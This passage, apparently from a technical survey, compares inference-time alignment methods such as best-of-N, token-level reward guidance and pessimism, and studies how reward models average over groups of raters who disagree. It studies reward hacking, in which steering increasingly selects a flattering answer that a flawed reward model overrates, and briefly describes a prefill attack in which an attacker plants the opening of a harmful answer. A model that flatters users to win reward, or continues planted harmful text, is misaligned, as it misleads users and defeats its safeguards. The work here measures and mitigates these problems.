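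*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model and trains the guide directly on comparisons. From an unfinished text, it samples one completion and produces a reference completion by always taking the base model's most likely token. The guide learns the probability that the sample beats the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two rewards. The reference is the same for every candidate token, so its reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. To keep training simple, PITA averages the win probability before converting it to log-odds, which again hides the difference between a reliable opening and a variable one. PITA did about as well as Q♯ with a known reward on tasks that included mathematics and sentiment, and better than Q♯ with a reward model learned from comparisons.

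A prefix scorer can also choose between longer pieces of text. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base model writes K candidate continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats from there. When the reward was simply the length of the answer, six candidates per block did as well as best-of-50. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance gave little improvement. Blocks gave much more, especially longer ones, but ordinary best-of-N still did better. A likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. On pairs of complete answers, they agreed with human choices 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model.

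### Finishing each candidate before choosing

If reward models are reliable only on complete answers, the program can complete the answer before scoring it. *Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) does this for each of ten candidate next tokens. It uses a model already trained for the reward to write the completions, because the average reward of the base model's completions has the weakness just described. That model has typically been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. If the available model was trained for a different reward, the method corrects each score by multiplying it by the ratio of the completion's probability under the wanted distribution to its probability under the available model.

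The method tends to overshoot the tilted distribution. A trained model's completions earn a high average reward partly by moving away from the base model, and the exact value subtracts beta times that distance. Chakraborty and colleagues also adjust the trained model's token probabilities instead of the base model's, so they steer twice. In the driving example, with a perfectly trained model and both settings at 1, the method would give "At" a probability of 0.80 instead of the target 0.73. They accept this because they measure success by the highest attainable reward. Their upper limit on the KL divergence from the original model grows with the length of the answer. Each estimate is also noisy when it uses only one completion per token.

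In the Transfer Q* paper's tests, GPT-4 rated the method's answers at least as good as Controlled Decoding's about two-thirds of the time. However, the version of Controlled Decoding tested had no trained prefix scorer, so the comparison overstates Transfer Q*'s advantage.

### Reward models that score tokens

The reward model can instead have a form that provides token scores from the start. In *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025), the reward model is itself a language model, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

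r(x, y) = log q(y1 | x) + log q(y2 | x, y1) + … + log q(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

Training uses the usual comparisons of whole answers, so nobody has to label prefixes. To write an answer, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by q raised to the power 1/beta, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each new token takes one pass through each model. The same multiplication can combine several rewards, which is how some methods adapt to individual users.

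This form doesn't limit which preferences the reward model can express. Subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any set of scores into log-probabilities without changing the Bradley-Terry predictions. Rescaling token by token is an approximation, because the reward model's probability for "At" reflects how good the answers starting with "At" are, but not how likely the base model is to write each of them. The error is small in the driving example, where "At" gets a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.73.

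GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers to those of ARGS in 65 per cent of comparisons and preferred ARGS's in 26 per cent. Against Transfer Q*, GenARM won 66 per cent and lost 28. The version of Transfer Q* tested stopped each completion after 20 tokens to save time, so its reward model was again usually scoring unfinished text. Against a model trained with DPO, GenARM won 48 per cent and lost 45. Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter base model, which closed more than 70 per cent of the gap in win rate between the base model and a DPO-trained version of it.

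A developer who has a DPO-trained model also has a token-level reward, because the formula for the tilted distribution can be solved for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward is beta times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the original model's. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compute this ratio for each possible next token and pick the token with the highest ratio. Without a safeguard this produces nonsense, because training can double the probability of a very rare token that is still a terrible choice. They therefore consider only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable under the trained model as its most probable token.

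Unlike the tilted distribution, the rule ignores the original model's odds among the tokens that pass the filter and follows the reward alone. The method had the highest average reward score on all six preference datasets and with all four models tested. In 502 comparisons by 40 human raters, it beat the DPO model's ordinary output in 59 per cent of cases and best-of-2 in 74 per cent. Best-of-4 matched it on one dataset, using about twice the compute, but best-of-50 did not match it on two others. However, with the smallest model, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary DPO output in one of the two tests, and results were mixed for models trained with PPO, whose probabilities don't encode the reward in the same way.

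### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Grammar or the preceding words nearly determine most tokens in an answer, so steering those tokens gains little. The method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) intervenes only where the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which replacement token would raise the score most, inserts that token, and lets the base model continue until the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. At Lin and Zhang's preferred entropy threshold, inserted tokens made up about 10 per cent of the text.

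The clearest gain came against an attack in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time against the unguided 8-billion-parameter model, 34 per cent against best-of-64 and 26 per cent against the gradient method. Drawing more samples doesn't help much if nearly every continuation of the planted opening is harmful, but inserting one token can steer the sentence away from harm. The gradient method also refused a few more harmless requests (3.6 per cent, compared with 0.4 for best-of-64).

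On a hard multiple-choice test, the method reached 54.0 per cent accuracy, against 44.1 without guidance and 52.5 for best-of-64, and took less than a third of best-of-64's running time. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradients and only chose among sampled segments, accuracy was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the gain did not come from the gradients. However, the attack's success rate rose from 26 to 38 per cent without them. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, the advantage over best-of-64 was smaller on most tests. The method also scores unfinished text with a standard reward model, so the objection of Rashid and colleagues applies to it too.

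### Compared with reranking

The table counts model passes for one 500-token answer. The counts are only a rough guide to compute, because a pass over a finished answer takes more compute than a pass for one new token, and reward models are often much smaller than base models.

| Method | Passes to write text | Passes to score it | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 | Finished answers |
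| Controlled Decoding, six blocks of 32 tokens at a time | 3,000 | 96 | A model that can continue a given text |
| ARGS, ten candidate tokens | 500 | 5,000 | Token probabilities |
| GenARM | 500 | 500 | Token probabilities and a shared vocabulary |
| Alignment-Aware Decoding | 500 | 500 | Token probabilities from the model before and after DPO |
| Transfer Q*, ten full completions per token | about 1.25 million | 5,000 | Token probabilities from a trained model |

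Xu and colleagues generated 128 tokens with 7-billion-parameter models on one graphics card. This took about 7 seconds with GenARM, 8 with ARGS and 131 with Transfer Q*, even with its shortened completions. The size of the scorer also matters. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token with a small reward model adds 47 per cent to the compute of a 7-billion-parameter base model, while best-of-10 adds 900 per cent. Unlike reranking, token-level guidance has to wait for the scorer before each new token, but it lets the user see the text as it is written.

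Access to the model often determines which method can be used. Without token probabilities, the only usable methods in the table are best-of-N and, if the interface lets a program continue a partly written answer, the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding. Methods that multiply the probabilities of two models also need both models to divide text into the same tokens. Prefix scorers are less tied to one model. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with a different base model without retraining the scorer, and it still worked well.

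Token-level guidance can also move much further from the base model than best-of-N, because the KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. Raising one of two equally likely tokens from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.02 nats, but doing that 500 times gives 10 nats. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to move that far. This helps when good answers are rare. Zhou and colleagues tested a path-finding puzzle in which the base model guessed the first step at random and so usually failed. Guidance corrected the first step and brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, while models retrained with several other methods still guessed at random.

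Guiding the model at every token also makes scoring errors more harmful. A scorer that rates the wrong token slightly above the right one can do so hundreds of times in one answer, and each choice changes the text it scores next. Xu and colleagues report that ARGS often produced gibberish as answers grew longer. Reranking rarely fails this way because the base model writes every candidate in full. It fails when no candidate is good or when the reward model overrates a bad one.

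Direct comparisons of answer quality give conflicting results. Best-of-N won on helpfulness in the tests by Mudgal and colleagues and by Rashid and colleagues, while GenARM beat best-of-16 at every model size tested. The GenARM experiment used a different kind of reward model for each method, trained on the same data, so the result may reflect the reward models as much as the steering methods. Zhou and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they used the same scorer for both methods. On the school word problems, the scorer raised accuracy from 69.1 to 78.4 per cent as a token-level guide and to 85.9 per cent when it chose among eight unguided answers. Choosing among eight guided answers gave 86.0 per cent. Guiding a single answer therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that came from choosing among eight unguided ones, but guidance added almost nothing when the scorer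 could choose among eight.

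## Choosing how hard to optimise before the answers get worse

In the driving example so far, the reward model's scores have matched the answers' true quality. Suppose the base model can also give a fifth answer, E, which flatters the user: "You know your father better than any doctor, so trust your instincts." E has a base probability of 0.01, and the other four probabilities shrink by 1 per cent to make room. The reward model gives E a score of 5, but its true quality is 0. For the other four answers, the score still equals the true quality.

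| N | Best-of-N returns E | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.32 | 2.13 |
| 7 | 7% | 2.52 | 2.18 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.78 | 2.04 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.80 | 0.18 |

The average score rises with every extra sample, but true quality peaks at N = 7 and by N = 64 is worse than with no steering. This is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. An eighth sample would raise the average quality of the ordinary answers by 0.018, but it would also add a 1 per cent chance of drawing E in place of an answer worth about 2.36, which would lower average quality by 0.024.

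Tilting does even worse here. At beta = 1, the tilted distribution gives E a probability of 0.20, and average true quality is 1.56, below the base model's 1.60. Average true quality peaks at only 1.70, when beta is about 1.8. The size of the error matters because tilting multiplies E's probability by exp(5/beta). Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 2.5 for E would do as much harm as a score of 5. A token-level method that reproduced the tilted distribution perfectly would have the same fault as tilting.

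Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect systematically in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model to represent true quality and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As best-of-N and reinforcement learning against the proxies moved further from the base model, the gold score rose and then fell. Later experiments have found the same pattern when quality is measured by whether answers are correct, as with school word problems.

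### How reward error and coverage limit the result

How much quality must a developer lose to an imperfect reward model? The answer given by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own answers, written ε². In the example it is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25. The other is coverage, which they measure against a distribution q that the developer would like to match:

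C = Σ q(y | x) × q(y | x) / p(y | x)

C is 1 if q equals the base model p, and it grows as the answers most likely under q become less likely under p. C is 1/0.297, or about 3.4, if q always gives answer A, and 10.1 if q always gives answer C.

They prove that every method that works by sampling and scoring has cases in which its average true quality falls short of q's by at least a quarter of √C × ε. More computation can't remove this shortfall. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall by

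R × C / N + √N × ε

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as q's. The second grows, because a larger pool reaches rarer answers, and a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about those. With the best N, the bound scales as ε to the power 2/3, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N can do no better. If ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is a shortfall of the order of 0.01, ten times the theoretical minimum.

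Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which more heavily penalises making a rare answer much more common. The procedure has three steps.

1. Sample and score N answers.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(r − λ, 0)/beta over the samples equals 1.
3. Go through the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(r − λ, 0), and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one further sample.

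An answer's weight now grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. In the example, with beta = 1 and a large pool, the cut-off is 0.65, E's probability is 4 per cent and average true quality is 1.89. For a given beta, quality also never falls below a fixed floor, however large N becomes, so the developer can choose N based on the available compute and tune only beta.

Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. On school word problems with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimism by 12.4 per cent. The setup favoured pessimism, because they picked the best beta for each task but kept N at 8,192. Even so, many of the differences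 were within the margin of error. They suggest this is because, according to their theory, a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

### Why measuring win rate changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among all methods that sample and score. This is compatible with the result from Huang and colleagues, who measure the average quality of the returned answer, because Sriraman and Block measure how often that answer beats one drawn from the base model.

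They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share of pairs of base-model answers that it puts in the wrong order. In the example, it misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two answers is E, which happens for 2 per cent of pairs. This measure suits best-of-N because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the choice of answer.

Suppose that E is dangerous and its true quality is −100 instead of 0. The squared error rises from 0.25 to about 110, while the pairwise error stays at 2 per cent. Average quality is now 0.60 at N = 1 and −4.6 at N = 7, so by that measure the developer should avoid best-of-N altogether. The true win rate still peaks at N = 7, at 77 per cent, because E was already the worst answer and the win rate does not depend on how badly an answer loses. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N is suboptimal using cases that also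 depend on rare answers with a large effect on the average. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly change a win rate.

Win rate is a reasonable measure for style or general helpfulness, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much. For medical or legal advice, a developer usually cares how bad the worst answers are, and a good win rate could hide them.

In both papers, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose sampling N answers and returning one at random from the top N/M by score. With M = 4 and a pool of 64, that means choosing from the 16 highest-scoring answers. In the example, this rule returns E 4 per cent of the time, whether the pool holds 64 answers or 64,000, and with a large pool the average true quality is 2.30. That is better than best-of-7 and better than pessimism, which reaches 2.08 at its best beta.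 Sriraman and Block prove that pessimism can be worse than their rule by any factor when measured by win rate. The developer still has to choose M, and at M = 100 the top hundredth of a large pool is almost entirely E.

### Finding the peak with trusted scores

The reward model's own scores don't show where true quality starts to fall, so the developer needs some outside measurement. HedgeTune, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses a one-time calibration set. The developer samples answers and scores each one twice, with the everyday reward model and with something more trustworthy, such as a larger reward model that would be too expensive to run on every question. The program converts the everyday scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. It then looks for the N at which the average true quality stops rising,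 by solving

∫ q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

where q(u) is the true quality at rank u. In the driving example, the solution is about 6.8, which rounds to 7. Similar equations give the best beta for soft best-of-N and the best setting for a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws N at random for each question. Because its average N need not be a whole number, best-of-Poisson allows finer control, and it closely approximates the tilted distribution.

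Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a scorer that was right except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant lower quality. When only the top 5 per cent of scores were wrong, soft best-of-N with a tuned beta achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward when overoptimisation appeared, but no steering was best when higher scores from the small model meant lower true quality throughout.

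The method relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as N changes. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose answers are good if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 41 per cent of the time at N = 1, 63 per cent at N = 3, 30 per cent at N = 30 and almost always at N = 1,000. This curve has two turning points, and solving the equation could give the lower one. A developer with calibration data should therefore plot average true quality across the full range of N before choosing a value.

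### Choosing N from logged outcomes

A company that already runs an assistant may not have a trusted score for every candidate answer, but it often has a log of prompts, the single answer each user received, and an outcome such as a rating. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a log to estimate how well best-of-N would have done.

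The developer can reweight the logged answers. For example, if best-of-N would return an answer three times as often as the base model does, that answer's outcome should count three times. Calculating the weight normally requires the probability of the answer's exact wording, which commercial interfaces don't reveal. But for best-of-N, the weight depends only on how the answer's score ranks among the base model's answers, and the developer can estimate that rank by sampling more answers to the same prompt and scoring them. The same extra samples can be used for every N under consideration, as long as there are at least about as many samples as the largest N.

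Weighting alone gives noisy estimates. The method therefore starts with a model's predictions of the outcome for the answers best-of-N would pick, then uses the weighted log to correct their average error. The estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with N = 256 and a poor predictor, the predictions alone were far off, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it 94 per cent of the time, but they were almost nine times as wide as at N = 8.

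The driving example shows why the estimate gets less precise as N grows. At N = 64, best-of-N returns E 47 times as often as the base model does, so each logged E gets a weight of 47. A log of 1,000 answers contains only about ten Es, and the estimate for N = 64 depends heavily on their outcomes.

Schweisthal and colleagues therefore offer two rules for choosing N. The simpler one takes the N with the highest estimate. The cautious one computes a lower confidence limit on the improvement over the base model for each N, adjusted for the number of settings compared. It then picks the N with the highest limit, or N = 1 if no limit is above zero. They tested both rules on school word problems with a 4-billion-parameter base model and a weak reward model. Fixing N at 256, or relying on the predictions alone, often made answers worse than no steering. Both rules did much better, and the cautious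 one made fewer harmful choices.

### Adapting the rule to each prompt

A single N for all prompts is a compromise, because a reward model may be reliable on arithmetic and easy to fool on personal advice. *Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), adjusts the selection rule for each prompt using the pattern of scores in the pool. The program rescales the scores so that the highest possible score is 1, takes roughly the top √N, and estimates a tail index κ, which is large when many candidates crowd close to the maximum. It then computes α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant the developer sets, and picks a candidate at random with weights

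(1 + (α − 1) × r / beta)^(1/(α − 1))

When α is close to 1, these are the exponential weights of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight grows linearly with the score, much as it does in pessimism. According to their analysis, strong steering helps when high scores are rare, because weak steering would rarely pick the few excellent candidates. When many candidates score near the top, strong steering increases risk and improves quality only slightly.

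The experiments used up to 1,024 candidates on two sets of mathematics problems and a multiple-choice test, with three base models and four reward models. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell with best-of-N and soft best-of-N. Pessimism levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism without the later drop. However, its tail estimate needs at least about 50 candidates to be reliable, more than many deployments would draw. The estimate also uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one.

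### Changing the score instead of the rule

A developer can also alter the reward before steering with it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer moves first by choosing a reward with values between 0 and a cap B, and the response is the tilted distribution for that reward. The paper proves that the best reward gives B to every answer whose original score is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. This threshold equals the average original score of the steered model's answers. The program estimates it by sampling answers from the base model, ten per prompt in the experiments, and repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

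In the driving example, with beta = 1 and B = 3, the threshold is 2.36. A and E both get 3, and the rest get 0. The cap removes E's lead over A, so E's probability drops from 20 to 3 per cent, and average true quality rises from 1.56 to 2.22. But shaping can't rank E below A, because it assumes the original ranking is correct.

In practice, the paper replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in score doesn't flip the reward. Shaping gave the highest average reward in every setting reported when added to ARGS and Controlled Decoding with 8-billion-parameter models, but the same reward model both steered the answers and scored them. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones in 67 per cent of comparisons on average.

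Pooling several reward models can correct the ranking itself. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* combines such a pool with a change to the base model's temperature. If two more reward models gave E a score of 1 and agreed with the first on everything else, E's average would be 2.33, just below A's 2.4. Pooling helps only if the models make different mistakes. Three models trained on comparisons from raters who enjoy flattery would probably all overrate E. Lowering the temperature can also help. For instance, squaring the base probabilities and rescaling them cuts E's probability from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent, but it also cuts that of C, the independent driving test, from 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

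*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the score of answers that look unfamiliar. A second model learns to make predictions about typical answers, and a large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the reward model may be unreliable there too. A penalty of more than 2.6 on E would put it below A. A good answer may also be unusual, and the penalty would lower its score too.

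### The assumption of one true reward

These methods take the reward model as given and are designed to limit the damage from its errors. Hanneke and colleagues ask when a developer can learn a reliable reward from data. In their setting, every answer is either acceptable or not, and the base model gives an acceptable one with probability at least γ. Each training prompt comes with several sampled answers, each labelled acceptable or not. For a new prompt, the program must pick an acceptable answer from a fresh set of samples. With γ = 0.1, about 46 samples are enough to include an acceptable answer 99 per cent of the time.

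Whether the program can learn to pick an acceptable answer depends on how flexible the set of possible reward functions is. The alignment dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number d of answer pairs, each pair responding to one prompt, for which the set contains a reward function for every one of the 2^d ways of making one answer in each pair acceptable and the other not. Knowing which answer is acceptable in some of these pairs doesn't help predict which is acceptable in the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. Their method learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

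The proof assumes that one function in the set labels every answer correctly. The other methods in this section rest on a similar assumption, that each answer has one true quality and the score measures it with some error. HedgeTune needs trusted scores of that quality, and the logged outcomes are assumed to be noisy measurements of it. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward means much when people only ever compare answers, but their win rate still uses a single correct ordering. If some users would value answer A far above its score of 2.4 and others far below, the score could be exactly right as an average. The reward model would then have no error on A by any of these measures, even though A would be a poor answer for some users.

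## Checking whether one score hides a disagreement

The scores in the driving example are averages over two groups of users. Group 1, 60 per cent of users, thinks an 84-year-old man should give up driving. Group 2, the other 40 per cent, thinks the decision is his. The two groups rate the answers, excluding the flattering answer E, as follows.

| Answer | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Weighted average |
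|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him to stop | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| B: back his choice to drive | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| C: agree to abide by an independent driving test | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D: a general answer that takes no side | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The last column is the fixed reward from the earlier sections. No user would rate A close to its score of 2.4, whereas every user would rate C at its score of 1.8. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell these two cases apart.

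### What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

A reward model that learned to predict individual ratings by least squares would arrive at these averages. Most reward models learn from comparisons instead, and the result can be quite different. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces the difference to hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In the paper's hypothetical example, an assistant for college applicants has mostly well-off users. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information low, and poorer students miss advice they badly need.

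Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. With more than two answers, the scores generally can't match the observed share of wins for every pair. Training instead finds scores that make each answer's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers in the order of their total observed wins.

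Suppose each user in the example chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, using their own ratings. Group 1 then picks A over D 95 per cent of the time and group 2 does so 27 per cent of the time, so A is picked over D 68 per cent of the time in the pooled data. The table gives the Borda counts for these noisy users, the scores a reward model would learn from them (shifted so that D again gets 1.0), and the Borda counts for noise-free users, who always pick the answer they rate higher.

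| Answer | Average rating | Borda count, noisy users | Learned score, noisy users | Borda count, noise-free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.62 | 1.81 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With noisy users, the learned scores are in the same order as the averages, but the gap between A and D shrinks from 1.4 to 0.81 because the two groups' strong preferences partly cancel out. Tilting by these scores would steer the model less at a given beta.

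With noise-free users, C comes first because everyone prefers C to D, while group 2 always prefers D to A. The ratings are the same as before, and only the consistency of the choices has changed. The ranking also depends on which answers raters see. If they never saw D, noise-free users would put A back on top, with a count of 0.60 against 0.50 for C, even though nobody's opinion of A or C had changed.

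Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. In the noise-free case, A would win if more than a third of group 1 falsely claimed to prefer D to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule is known for giving voters an incentive to misreport, and that training on pooled comparisons has the same problem.

They also show that the learned order matches the average ratings if individual users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. The driving example breaks this condition because users are 4 points apart on A and B but agree on C and D. In general, no learning algorithm can recover the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, if group 2's rating of B rose from 4 to 40, B's average would rise to 16, but noise-free users would make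 the same choices as before.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much user satisfaction is lost by relying on comparisons. They divide the best average satisfaction any output could achieve by the average satisfaction the method does achieve. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means users get half the average satisfaction that was possible. In the driving example, if noise-free comparisons lead the developer to return C, the ratio is 2.4/1.8, or 1.33.

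Their model puts ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and has each user follow the Bradley-Terry model after multiplying the ratings by a number k. (The paper calls this number beta, which here already means the price of moving away from the base model.) A large k means that users nearly always pick the answer they rate higher. The noisy users in the example have k = 4. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

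(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.07 for k = 4. The proof constructs a population in which the comparisons reveal nothing. On the example's scale, suppose that about 9 per cent of users rate one special answer 4 and all others 0, while everyone else rates the special answer 0 and the others 0.2. The few enthusiasts pick their favourite almost every time. The many lukewarm users lean slightly the other way, and every pair of answers ends up at 50–50. The special answer has an average rating of 0.37 and the others have 0.18, but nothing in the data shows which answer is special.

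Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It works directly from the win rates, without fitting scores, and looks for a distribution over answers that no other permitted distribution beats on average. In the driving example, with no limit on the distance from the base model, it would always return A, because A wins a majority against every other answer. A has the highest average, although group 2 rates it 0. Gölz and colleagues suggest that k might be about 4.6 in practice, which would mean users pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee is then 2.34, so users would get at least 43 per cent of the best possible average.

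Fitting one reward model gives weaker guarantees. If steering can move any distance from the base model, the distortion is at most the square of the formula above (4.3 for k = 4) and, for large k, at least about k. If the distance is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. This last result also applies to the tilted distribution, because it has the highest average score possible at its KL divergence.

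The exponential case depends on which pairs the raters saw. Suppose they mostly compared answers a and b with a popular third answer, c, and seldom with each other. The reward model then fits the frequent comparisons better than the rare one, and may rank a and b the wrong way round. If the base model almost never produces c, steering has to choose between a and b, where the scores are least reliable. When the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Collecting comparisons between answers the base model actually gives is a sensible precaution, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how much this would help.

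A good average can still leave some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, apply the same ratio to each group, comparing what the group receives with the best single output for that group. One of their tests used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The learning methods received one simulated comparison per person, and the ratings measured satisfaction. Compared with picking a coffee at random, Nash learning raised the population's average satisfaction but lowered the average for several subgroups. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random picks. That ratio fell to 1.08 when the choice could depend on group membership.

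### How much raters differ

In practice, raters often disagree. *FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, reports that annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the examples in the MultiPref dataset (about 10,000 comparisons) and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Many of the disagreements were over length, format or personal taste. Others arose because the request was unclear or because one answer refused it. Some of these disagreements would matter little to users, but a disagreement over whether to refuse is closer to the one in the driving example.

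Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The 1,761 answers averaged about three raters each, and the ratings differed in 85.3 per cent of cases.

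That figure overstates the conflict, because five-point ratings seldom match exactly. If three people held the same opinion but each chose at random between the same two neighbouring points, their ratings would still differ 75 per cent of the time. Differences between groups are better evidence of conflict. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These estimates come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average ratings.

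People within the same group also disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so a person's gender, politics or ethnicity only weakly predicts how they will rate an answer.

How developers combine the ratings affects the trained model. When Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using majority votes. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed gave less than a fifth of the reduction. Part of the advantage may come from having more training data, since both alternatives discard ratings.

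*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the widest survey, in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, so PRISM contains more disagreement than ordinary use would. Preferences differed even when people asked the same thing. One cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

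The ranking of the 21 models depended on who judged them. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model was chosen 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside three others. This is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

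Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with a low average rating. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 White Americans chose models that suited the US sample as a whole slightly better but suited non-White participants less well. Someone who looked only at the average would have preferred the White panels.

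### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven open reward models with people who answered opinion surveys. Each reward model scored every answer to a multiple-choice question. Yang turned the scores into probabilities, as soft best-of-N does, then measured how closely these matched the shares of respondents who had picked each answer. On questions based on PRISM, the overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the reward models, where 1 is a perfect match.

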